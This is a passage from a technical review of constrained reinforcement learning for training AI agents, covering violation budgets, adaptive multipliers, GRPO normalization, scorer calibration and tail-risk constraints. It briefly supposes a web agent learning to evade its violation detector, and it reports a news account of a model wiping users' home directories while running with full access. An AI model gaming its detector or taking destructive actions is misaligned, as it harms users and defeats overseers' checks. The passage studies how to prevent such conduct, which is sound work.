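Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general problem. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that it learns to do this. Adjusting the multipliers during training doesn't fully solve the problem either. Behavior averaged over the whole run can meet the requirements, but a developer can't stop training at some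 update and assume the current policy is close to the best one.

Their solution is to show the agent the current multipliers and keep updating them during use. For deletions, the agent would then stop asking before it deletes whenever its recent record was good, which few employers would want. It's simpler to keep λ well above 0.1, so that the agent always asks. That lowers the completion rate from 80.2% to 80%.

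If a fixed weight can do almost as well, the main advantage of a budget is that the developer doesn't have to search for the weight, which can be difficult. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot committed a very large number of violations, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

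In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, two robots exceeded the limit. A third, HalfCheetah, averaged 13.9% but earned a reward of −0.4, compared with 1,547 with an adaptive multiplier. The adaptive multiplier left three robots slightly over the limit, at up to 26.7%. On Walker2d, the fixed weight met the limit and earned more reward than the adaptive multiplier, 824 against 592.

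An overall budget can still allow frequent violations on one type of task. If only a tenth of the tasks involve a deletion, an agent can skip the confirmation question in 20% of those and still meet an overall budget of 2%. A separate budget for deletion tasks would prevent this. Averages also don't show how bad the worst attempts are, so a developer worried about rare disasters would constrain the tail of the cost distribution instead.

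### Budgets that the agent can't meet

An agent that does nothing commits no violations, so in principle a web agent can meet any positive budget. This makes Slater's condition easy to satisfy, but it also means a budget that is impossible to meet while doing the task can lead to the inaction trap.

Suppose the budget is 2%, but the detector wrongly flags 5% of compliant attempts. An agent that always asks is then over budget. It can lower its recorded violation rate to 2% by attempting only 40% of its tasks, but this cuts its completion rate from 80% to 32%. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier λ rises by 0.015 per update. The expected reward per attempt after the penalty, 0.8 − 0.05λ, stays positive until λ reaches 16, so the agent may seem fine for roughly a thousand updates while λ climbs. A multiplier that keeps rising while the violation rate stays flat is therefore a reason to check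 the detector.

One safeguard is to add a second constraint, such as requiring at least 50% task completion. In this example, no agent could satisfy both constraints, so both multipliers would grow without limit. The developer would at least see that the requirements conflict, instead of getting an agent that leaves most of its tasks unfinished.

Robots can face situations in which they cannot avoid harm, for example after someone pushes them. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) maximizes reward subject to safety when a safe course exists, and minimizes the worst harm when none does. With an ordinary multiplier, an agent would minimize the worst harm only as λ approaches infinity. A web agent can usually avoid harm by stopping, so it needs this distinction less often than a robot does.

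If the budget is exactly 0, the multiplier can never fall, because the observed rate can't be below 0, and every false alarm raises it permanently. Slater's condition also fails, because no policy has a cost below 0. Tessler and colleagues cap the multiplier λ, but once it reaches the cap, it is a fixed penalty. If the agent must never take an action, it makes more sense to have a program block that action and to use a small positive budget for training.

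### Late multipliers and oscillation

The agent takes time to respond to a change in λ, and the multiplier keeps moving in the meantime. Here is a made-up run with a budget of 0.02 and a step size of 0.5:

| Update | Violation rate | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +0.09 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.10 | +0.04 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.41 |
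| 6 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.40 |

The first update raised λ above 0.1, the level above which asking is worthwhile, but by the time the agent has changed its behavior, λ is 0.4. After another 30 updates without violations, λ is back at 0.1. If it falls any further, skipping again scores better than asking, and the cycle restarts. If λ had peaked above 0.6, the early agent from the fixed-penalty example would have scored better by giving up.

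A smaller step size reduces the overshoot but makes the multiplier λ grow more slowly. With η = 0.01, λ would need 36 updates at a 30% violation rate to pass 0.1, and until then training would reward skipping the question. By that point the agent might hardly ever ask, so there would be few examples of asking that training could reinforce.

Achiam and colleagues saw a similar delay with the four-legged robot. Its costs stayed close to the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked because the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough. Starting with a very high multiplier isn't a reliable fix. In simpler tasks, an initial value of 1,000 kept costs within the limit but greatly reduced reward. A multiplier that starts high can also fall over time and be too low when the agent learns something new.

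Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a solution from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past excesses over the budget, so it responds to history. They add a term for the current excess and one for how fast the cost is changing. In outline, with e_k = Ĉ_k − d as the excess at update k,

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big)$$

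In the run above, the last term would have lowered λ from update 3 onward, because the violation rate was falling.

This gives the developer three constants to tune instead of one step size. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that on one simulated driving task, reducing K_D from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from 51% to nearly 100%. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that the running sum can also grow very quickly when the budget is tight and the agent starts out unsafe. Web agents trained only on task success would often start out unsafe. To limit this growth, the paper replaces the sum with a weighted average that gradually reduces the weight of old excesses.

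### Constrained Policy Optimization and its alternatives

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, avoids the lag by calculating a new multiplier for every update. It looks for the best small change Δ to the model's weights:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C - d) + b^{\top}\Delta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta$$

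Here g and b are the directions in which reward and cost increase fastest, and H measures how much a change in the weights alters the agent's behavior. The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the budget, and the second limits the size of the step. If no step satisfies both, CPO takes a step chosen only to lower the cost.

In the simpler robot tasks, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit, while an ordinary multiplier often overshot or undershot it. But CPO's theoretical guarantee is loose. The cost can exceed the budget by up to √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is about 1,400ε. Each update also requires repeated calculations with H, followed by a search for an acceptable step length. The networks in these experiments had only two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units,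 so the results don't show whether these updates would be practical for a language model with billions of weights.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) is closer to the basic loop. It trains one value model on the penalized reward and updates the multiplier more slowly than the agent. Tessler and colleagues proved that it converges to a policy within the budget, assuming that gradient descent on the cost always ends at such a policy. They justify this assumption with the example of a robot that applies no torque. The equivalent for a web agent is doing nothing, so the proof doesn't rule out the inaction trap.

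Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed weight κ but change the shape of the penalty. Many earlier penalty methods do nothing until the agent exceeds its budget, so the pressure arrives suddenly. Their method, IP3O, applies this function to x, the estimated amount by which the cost exceeds the budget:

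$$\text{penalty}(x) = \kappa \times \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Over budget, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. Under budget, it becomes a small bonus that levels off, so the agent gains less and less from becoming more cautious. However, with a budget of 2%, a web agent's x can never fall below −0.02. With α = 1, the slope there is still 98% of its full value, so the incentive to become more cautious hardly weakens. With α = 0.02, the slope there would fall to 37%.

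Hazra and colleagues proved that κ must be at least as large as the largest multiplier in the ideal solution. That multiplier is 0.1 in the deletion task, but a developer wouldn't normally know its value.

| Method | How it sets the weight | Separate value model for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic multiplier with GRPO | Adjusts it after each batch | No |
| CPO | Recalculates it for each update | Yes, to estimate cost advantages |
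| RCPO | Adjusts it slowly | No, one model predicts reward minus λ × cost |
| IP3O | The developer fixes κ | Yes |

A separate value model for violations uses more memory and is hard to train when violations are rare. This makes the basic multiplier attractive for language models, although GRPO changes the strength of the penalty when it divides by the standard deviation.

### From robots to language models

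*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied the multiplier method to chatbots. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model and a cost model on these judgments. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score, so scores can fall on either side of a threshold of 0. With a budget of zero violations, the count can't fall below the threshold.

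They originally wanted every answer to satisfy the constraint, but settled for the average because the stricter version is hard to train. They used PPO with separate advantages for reward and cost, and updated the multiplier on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C$$

Here J_C is the average cost relative to the threshold, and α is the step size. The multiplier λ stays positive, but it changes more slowly when it is small. With α = 0.04 and J_C = 1, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 0.04, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.0004. So if λ has fallen a long way while the model was behaving safely, it recovers slowly when harmful answers return.

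Three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. Each round used fresh preference data, and the later ones added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't all be due to the multiplier. A comparison with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 is more informative about the multiplier's effect. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still preferred the answers from the adaptive method. A weight between 2 and 5 might have matched it.

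*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same kind of update to models that also read images, which web agents working from screenshots do as well.

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) train two models instead of the three in Dai and colleagues' method (reward, cost and chatbot), and they need no value model for cost. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They first train one model on helpfulness preferences, then use it as the source of reward information while training a second on harmlessness preferences.

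Their theoretical guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the training iterations, so the last one may not meet the budget. In practice, they also relied heavily on fixed weights, running the main version with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adaptive version started from the λ = 2 model and improved on it substantially in under an hour of extra training, using a cost model from Dai and colleagues' project. Both versions scored best on the TruthfulQA questions, but below Dai and colleagues' final model on the safety test set. The scoring used reward and cost models from that same project, so the adaptive version may have had an advantage over the fixed one.

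### From a single answer to actions on a website

Dai and colleagues assign the whole cost to the last token of an answer and train only on single-turn conversations. Their cost model can judge an answer by reading it together with the question. A click on Delete doesn't by itself show whether it was safe, so a web agent's cost has to depend on the history and on what the application did.

The agent's behavior also determines how many chances it has to break a rule. A chatbot gives one answer per prompt, while a web agent might delete no records in one attempt and three in the next. Under a budget of 0.02 violations per attempt, an agent that deletes three records per attempt can skip the question for only 0.67% of deletions, compared with 2% for an agent that deletes one. The multiplier can therefore rise just because the agent has become better at reaching the Delete button.

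A developer could set the budget per deletion instead. Requiring that at most 2% of deletions be unconfirmed is the same as requiring

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{unconfirmed deletions} - 0.02 \times \text{all deletions}\,\big] \le 0$$

This fits the CMDP if each unconfirmed deletion has a cost of 0.98, each confirmed one has a cost of −0.02, and the budget is 0. Because costs can now be negative, the multiplier can fall as well as rise. But the agent can offset one unconfirmed deletion with 49 confirmed ones, so the detector should assign the −0.02 cost only to confirmed deletions that the task requires.

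## How group normalization changes the strength of a penalty

A violation budget works only if raising the multiplier λ makes the agent commit fewer violations. In GRPO, raising λ may have no effect, because the algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which also increases with λ.

### When raising λ has no effect

Suppose four attempts at the deletion task all fail, and in the first and last of them the agent deleted a record without asking. The outcome rewards are all 0, so the penalized rewards are −λ, 0, 0 and −λ. Their mean is −λ/2 and their standard deviation is λ/2, which gives advantages of

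$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/2}{\lambda/2} = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0 + \lambda/2}{\lambda/2} = 1$$

The four advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1 whether λ is 0.01 or 100. If λ is 0, the rewards are equal and there is no update. In such a group, λ therefore controls only whether the penalty has an effect, not how large that effect is. The same is true when all four attempts succeed.

An algorithm with a budget could therefore keep raising λ without changing how it updates the agent on these groups. In a training log, this would look much like the effect of a detector with too many false alarms. To tell the two causes apart, a developer can take a saved batch, double λ and recompute the advantages. If the advantages hardly change, normalization is at least part of the problem.

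### How one denominator changes every weight

When outcomes differ as well as costs, λ has some effect. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derived how much. Let σ_O and σ_C be the standard deviations of the outcome and the cost within a group, and let Z_O and Z_C be their standardized values, so that Z_C = (C − mean)/σ_C. Subtracting the group mean from R = O − λC and dividing by its standard deviation σ_R gives

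$$A_i = \frac{\sigma_O}{\sigma_R}\,Z_{O,i} \;-\; \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_R}\,Z_{C,i}$$

The two fractions are the effective weights on success and on violations. Both depend on λ because σ_R depends on λ. For example, a group of four attempts might contain one success with a violation, one success without, one failure with a violation and one failure without. Both standard deviations are then 0.5 and the covariance is 0, so Li and Shi's variance formula gives σ_R = 0.5√(1 + λ²).

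| λ | Effective weight on success | Effective weight on violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Raising λ 20-fold little more than doubles the weight on violations but cuts the weight on success by almost 90%. With several constraints, constraint k has an effective weight of λ_kσ_k/σ_R, so raising one multiplier changes all the weights.

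Within a single group, standardization preserves the ratio between the weights on success and the penalty set by the penalized reward. This ratio can change when the update averages over many groups. Suppose that only success varies in group A and only violations vary in group B. Standardization gives the success differences in A and the penalty differences in B the same standard deviation, for any λ above 0. The balance between finishing tasks and following rules then depends on how many groups of each kind the batch contains, not on λ.

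Girgis and colleagues also calculated how the update g from one group responds to a multiplier:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda_k} = -\frac{N_k}{\sigma_R} + \frac{D}{\sigma_R^3}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, C_k)$$

Here N_k is the direction in weight space that makes violations of rule k more likely, and D is the whole update before it is divided by σ_R. The first term pushes the model away from violations more strongly, as a developer would want. The second term rescales the whole update, including the parts for success and for the other rules. For the four failed attempts, R = −λC, so D = −λN, σ_R = λσ_C and the covariance is −λσ_C². The second term is then N/(λσ_C), which exactly cancels the first.

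### Standardizing each signal separately

The alternative, which Girgis and colleagues call Constrained GRPO, is to standardize the outcome and each cost on their own and only then apply the weights:

$$A_i = \lambda_O\,Z_{O,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k\,Z_{C_k,i}$$

In their version, the weights add up to 1, so raising one still lowers the others, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the group. The four failed attempts now get advantages of −λ, λ, λ and −λ, and a higher multiplier strengthens the penalty. Li and Shi's two-channel method also normalizes outcomes and penalties separately, but with fixed weights.

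*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made the same change for training with several rewards. In its example, one of two attempts meets neither of two goals. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other attempt meets one goal or both. Standardizing each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the other attempt meets both. GDPO then standardizes the combined advantages across the whole batch. With an adaptive multiplier, that last step could bring back some of the original problem, because a larger λ would also increase the batch's standard deviation.

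Separate standardization distorts the penalty in its own way. If a fraction p of the attempts in a group contain a violation, each of them has a standardized cost of √((1 − p)/p). For a group of eight:

| Attempts with a violation | Standardized cost, violating | Standardized cost, compliant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A lone violation thus incurs 2.65 times the penalty of a violation in a group with four. This is useful late in training, when violations are rare and their penalty might otherwise have little influence on the update. However, a lone false alarm gets the same standardized penalty of 2.65. Severity weights also lose much of their effect. If one attempt in eight opened a forbidden report, with a penalty of 0.1, and the others did nothing wrong, its standardized penalty would be 2.65, the same as if it had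 deleted a record without asking, with a penalty of 1. A developer could preserve the difference by giving each kind of violation its own multiplier.

If all eight attempts skip the question, the costs are equal and still provide no gradient, however high λ rises.

The update also no longer follows the Lagrangian exactly. In the Lagrangian, one violation counts as much as λ successes in every group. After separate standardization, with a weight of 1 on success, one violation counts as much as λσ_O/σ_C successes, which varies between groups and during training. In the deletion task, asking becomes worthwhile under the Lagrangian once λ passes 0.1. With large groups, standardization changes this threshold to about 0.14 when the agent skips the question half the time, and to about 0.035 when it skips 2% of the time.

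Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original objective, but justify it by its stability. The multiplier update still compares the actual violation rate with the budget. So if training settles at a λ between 0 and its maximum, the agent's violation rate matches the budget, but the agent may not complete as many tasks as it could within that budget.

Subtracting the mean without dividing would avoid this mismatch. Liu and colleagues tried it on a tool-calling task with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as with GDPO but never reliably learned the required format. GDPO did better than ordinary GRPO on both correctness and format.

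### Results in a gridworld, in driving and in mathematics

Girgis and colleagues compared the two orders of combination in three settings. The simplest was a 10 × 10 grid, where a small neural network had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery drop below 10%. Each kind of violation had a budget of 1%. When they combined the signals first, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they standardized the signals separately, the rates rose toward the budget, and the five runs were more consistent.

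They also tried a range of fixed weights. When the signals were combined before standardization, a lava weight of only 0.01 almost eliminated steps onto lava, much like the on-off switch in the four failed attempts. Standardizing the signals separately gave more gradual control, and the agent reached the goal more often. The usual method of combining them first was therefore too strict in this setting.

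The penalty was too lenient in the driving experiment. Qwen2.5-VL-3B planned four-second trajectories in NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. The reward covered progress and comfort. At least 99% of trajectories had to meet each constraint: avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area, and go in the right direction. The overall score in the table is 0 for any scene with a serious violation.

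| Method | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, standardized separately | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
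| Constrained GRPO, standardized separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

When the signals were combined before standardization, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance never reached 99% in training and the car kept making more progress. A likely reason is that only progress and comfort varied in groups where all 16 trajectories stayed on the road, so standardization gave them full strength however small their weights were.

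Neither version of Constrained GRPO reached 99% on collisions or the drivable area in these test scenes. PPO with multipliers had fewer collisions and did better on the synthetic scenes, though it made less progress and needed a second 3-billion-parameter model to predict values. The results are good evidence for standardizing separately within GRPO, but weaker evidence for choosing GRPO over PPO when safety matters most.

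For mathematics, the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5 models for short solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. The constraints required 99% of answers to have the right format, 99% to be integers, and 75%, 90% or 95% to be correct, depending on model size. These are the shares of correct answers on test problems:

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required in training | 75% | 90% | 95% |
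| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, standardized separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

GDPO also standardizes each reward separately, so its lower scores suggest that the budgets helped too. At 7 billion parameters, its solutions were less often correct but shorter, averaging 127 tokens instead of 257. All the models met their requirements on the training problems but missed the correctness requirement on the test problems. A web agent could likewise stay within its violation budget during training and exceed it on new websites.

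### Mixed results elsewhere

In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed near its peak when the rewards were standardized separately, but peaked early and then declined when they were combined before standardization. By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that none of its four GDPO variants beat a simpler baseline. One crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so normalization wasn't the only problem. The paper attributes the other failures to the additional signals diluting the signal for correct answers.

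A web agent with separately standardized penalties for eight rules could have the same problem, because success would be only one of nine signals. Adaptive multipliers should reduce this dilution of the success signal, since each one falls toward 0 once the agent is well within that rule's budget. *What Broke & Why* recommends counting secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. For safety costs, that would leave violations in failed attempts without a penalty.

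Constrained GRPO has been tested once on a language-model agent that acts over several turns. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B to act as a family doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. The untrained model missed 89.6% of the necessary referrals. Ordinary GRPO lowered this to 83.6% and Constrained GRPO to 82.1%, so the agent was still far from safe. The difference between the two methods was three patients out of 201, which could easily be chance. Diagnostic accuracy improved more clearly, from 48.5% with ordinary GRPO to 52.2% with Constrained GRPO.

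### When the scorer misleads the multiplier

Separate standardization lets λ affect the update, but its value may still be wrong. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) studied this with Qwen3-VL-2B, which answered single requests that included images. Han set one budget that allowed harmful help on 10% of harmful requests and another that allowed refusals of 10% of harmless ones. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that each response was harmful or a refusal.

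GRPO mainly needs a scorer that ranks responses correctly, but the multiplier needs one whose average is correct. Suppose the scorer's average is too high by b, the budget is d and the true violation rate is h. Han proved that λ can stop moving in only three situations:

| Where λ settles | True violation rate |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and its maximum | h = d − b |
| At 0 | h ≤ d − b |
| At its maximum | h ≥ d − b |

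The scorer's average refusal probability on harmless requests was 18% when the labeled rate was 2%, so b was 0.16. Meeting a budget of 0.10 would have required a refusal rate of −6%, which was impossible. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising, to between 1.5 and 3.0, and pushed the model away from refusing, which worked against the harm budget. Even with separate standardization, the share of harmful answers was 7.6%, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO without a budget.

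A detector that misses violations causes the reverse error, making the measured rate too low. If a rule program catches 76% of unconfirmed deletions and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 2% means the true rate is about 2.6%.

Han tested the prediction by distorting the probabilities from a different scorer without changing their order. Raising each one to the power of 0.3 made them too high, and both multipliers rose to their cap of 10 in all three runs. Cubing them made them too low, so the multipliers fell to 0 and 12.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scores. A budget can therefore become useless even when the scorer ranks responses as well as before.

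The other failure is the cancellation already seen in the four failed attempts. For a harmful request, the reward before the penalty is 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm, so the penalized reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ. When Han corrected the scorer but kept standard GRPO, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, and 10.2% of answers were harmful, no better than with no budget.

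### Calibrating the scorer

To correct the scorer, Han had a larger model, Qwen3.8-Max, label about 200 responses for each question the scorer was asked. The responses came from a training run without budgets. Han then used an isotonic map, a step function that never decreases, to convert each score into the rate at which those labels confirmed it. This reduced the bias to about 0.01.

The penalty and the multiplier update used the corrected scores, but the ordinary reward used the raw scores because GRPO learns from differences between scores, and the correction is a step function that gives many different responses the same score. In a test with the other scorer, using the corrected scores for the reward as well resulted in 7.0% harmful answers instead of 5.7%.

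The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs:

| How the advantage is computed | No budget | Budget, raw scores | Budget, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, then standardized (GRPO) | 8.9 | not reported | 10.2 |
| Combined, mean subtracted only | 13.1 | 11.9 | 6.1 |
| Standardized separately, then combined | 8.9 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

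Both repairs were necessary for the fall from 8.9% to 4.8%, and calibration contributed more than the budget with raw scores. Subtracting only the mean, which follows the Lagrangian more closely, reached 6.1% but moved the model about half as far from its starting point. On HADES, a set of attacks not used in training or calibration, the full method lowered harmful answers from 28.9% to 12.8%.

Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on a held-out set of 100 and stayed at 2% or less on a broader set of 400. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests lowered harmful answers to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the 100 harmless requests.

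Qwen3.8-Max labeled the calibration data and also judged the final results, which might favor the calibrated model. Han checked this with a calibration map based on labels from Llama-3.3-70B. With only the mean subtracted, 6.6% of answers were harmful using Llama's labels, compared with 6.1% using Qwen's, so the choice of labeler made little difference.

In one calibrated run of 80 steps, the corrected estimates stayed within 0.03 of the labeled rates after step 20. An error of 0.03 is larger than the entire 2% budget in the deletion task. If a web agent learned to evade its detector, the calibration map would become outdated because the old labels wouldn't include the new kind of violation, and a developer would have to label fresh trajectories during training.

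### A multi-step test with robots

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate standardization to a robot arm that has to move objects without touching obstacles. The robot trains inside a video model that predicts what its camera would see, so training causes no real collisions. For each of 16 simulated attempts, one classifier estimates task success and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. The cost is the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps, with a budget of 0.2.

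The researchers tested the robot on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which Level I resembles the training tasks and Level II moves the obstacles. Safe success means finishing the task without a collision. SafeVLA, the strongest competitor, is also trained under a safety constraint, but without imagined attempts.

| Method | Task success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Safe success, Level II |
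|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 49.6% |

On Level I, about 17% of the tasks that SafeDojo completed involved a collision, down from 25% after imitation. The share was the same for SafeVLA, so SafeDojo's lead over it comes from completing more tasks. On a real robot, SafeDojo finished 76% of attempts at five tasks and 70% of attempts without a collision, though the number of trials was small.

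Making the multiplier adaptive changed safe success less than changing its starting value did. On one simulated task, safe success was 48% with an adaptive multiplier and 46% with a fixed one. When the researchers varied the adaptive multiplier's starting value, safe success was 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a bad starting value. Browser attempts are slow, so web-agent training can also be short, and a developer might still have to search for a good λ.

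The final average cost in the video model was 0.101, within the budget of 0.2. But this is a predicted cost for imagined attempts, and the researchers note that it doesn't establish that the robot meets the constraint in use. They also didn't compare standardizing the signals separately with combining them first, so the robot results don't show how much the order mattered.

### Browser tasks

None of the published experiments with Constrained GRPO, Han's calibrated budgets or SafeDojo used a browser. The problem is still relevant to web agents, because GRPO is the dominant algorithm for training agents that use graphical interfaces, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026). *WebFactory* (2026), for example, trains a 3-billion-parameter web agent by standardizing one total reward per trajectory. If a developer subtracted λC(τ) from that reward, the multiplier λ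 would cancel in every group whose trajectories all had the same task outcome.

Ma, Yue and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment on web tasks in *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*. They used multipliers to train an agent that compares prices, submits forms and moves between pages. Adding budgets raised task completion from 72.3% to 74.8% and lowered the failure rate from 18.2% to 16.1%. However, the budgets limited page requests, delays and failed operations, not violations of a user's or employer's rules. The agent also learned with a value network instead of GRPO, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of group normalization.

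## Constraining rare and severe violations

Even when a multiplier brings a web agent's violation rate exactly to its budget, the budget permits some violations. At a rate of 1%, an agent that attempts 100,000 tasks breaks a rule in 1,000 of them. An employer might tolerate 1,000 visits to a forbidden report, but probably not 1,000 payments to the wrong account, mistaken deletions or disclosures of customer data, because they may be irreversible.

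Averaging also makes many small violations equivalent to one severe violation. If a misdirected internal message has a severity weight of 1 and a wiped database has a weight of 1,000, then 1,000 misdirected messages add as much to the average as one wiped database.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that, in a handful of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 accidentally wiped a user's home directory while running with full access and no sandbox. OpenAI said that this happens extremely rarely but shouldn't happen at all. A positive budget can't meet that standard because it allows some deletions. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, but a lower rate doesn't guarantee that they never happen.

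### Probability limits and hard constraints

One alternative is to limit the probability that an attempt contains any violation:

$$P\Big(\sum_t c_t > 0\Big) \le \delta$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a limit on the probability of any violation a joint chance constraint. With a binary cost (1 if an attempt contains any violation, 0 otherwise), the average cost equals this probability, so a 2% budget is already a probability limit. If the cost instead counts violations, the probability can't exceed the average count, so a budget of 0.02 violations per attempt also keeps the probability at or below 2%, but it can be stricter than necessary. For example, an agent that deletes five records without asking in 1% of its attempts, and commits no other violations, averages 0.05 violations per attempt, which exceeds the count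 budget even though the agent meets the 2% probability limit.

A limit on how often any violation occurs ignores severity. A developer could instead limit the probability of a loss above some threshold, for example by allowing at most 0.1% of attempts to lose more than $100. This kind of limit is called a value-at-risk constraint, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents a training method for it. The constraint still treats a loss of $101 the same as a loss of $1 million.

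A hard constraint requires every attempt to stay within a limit, with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent, at each turn, either stops or takes an action that earns 1 point and causes 1 unit of damage. If the average damage may be at most 5, the paper's optimal policy continues with probability 5/6 at each turn. About 17% of attempts then cause no damage, while about 13% cause more than 10 units. If the damage may never exceed 5, the agent continues five times and then stops, which earns the same average reward and causes 5 units of damage in every attempt.

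The limit for payments and deletions would be 0. Training alone can't strictly meet this limit, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to every possible token, including those that would make the agent press Delete.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction of trajectories, so it depends on both how often severe losses occur and how large they are. Suppose that of 100 trajectories, 95 have a loss of 0, four have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The mean loss is 14/100 = 0.14. The worst 5% are the five trajectories with a nonzero loss, and their average loss is 14/5 = 2.8.

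For a tail fraction α, here 0.05, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big[\,\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; C - \eta)\big]\Big]$$

The best η separates the tail from the other losses. With η = 1, only the loss of 10 exceeds η, and the formula gives 1 + (9/100)/0.05 = 2.8.

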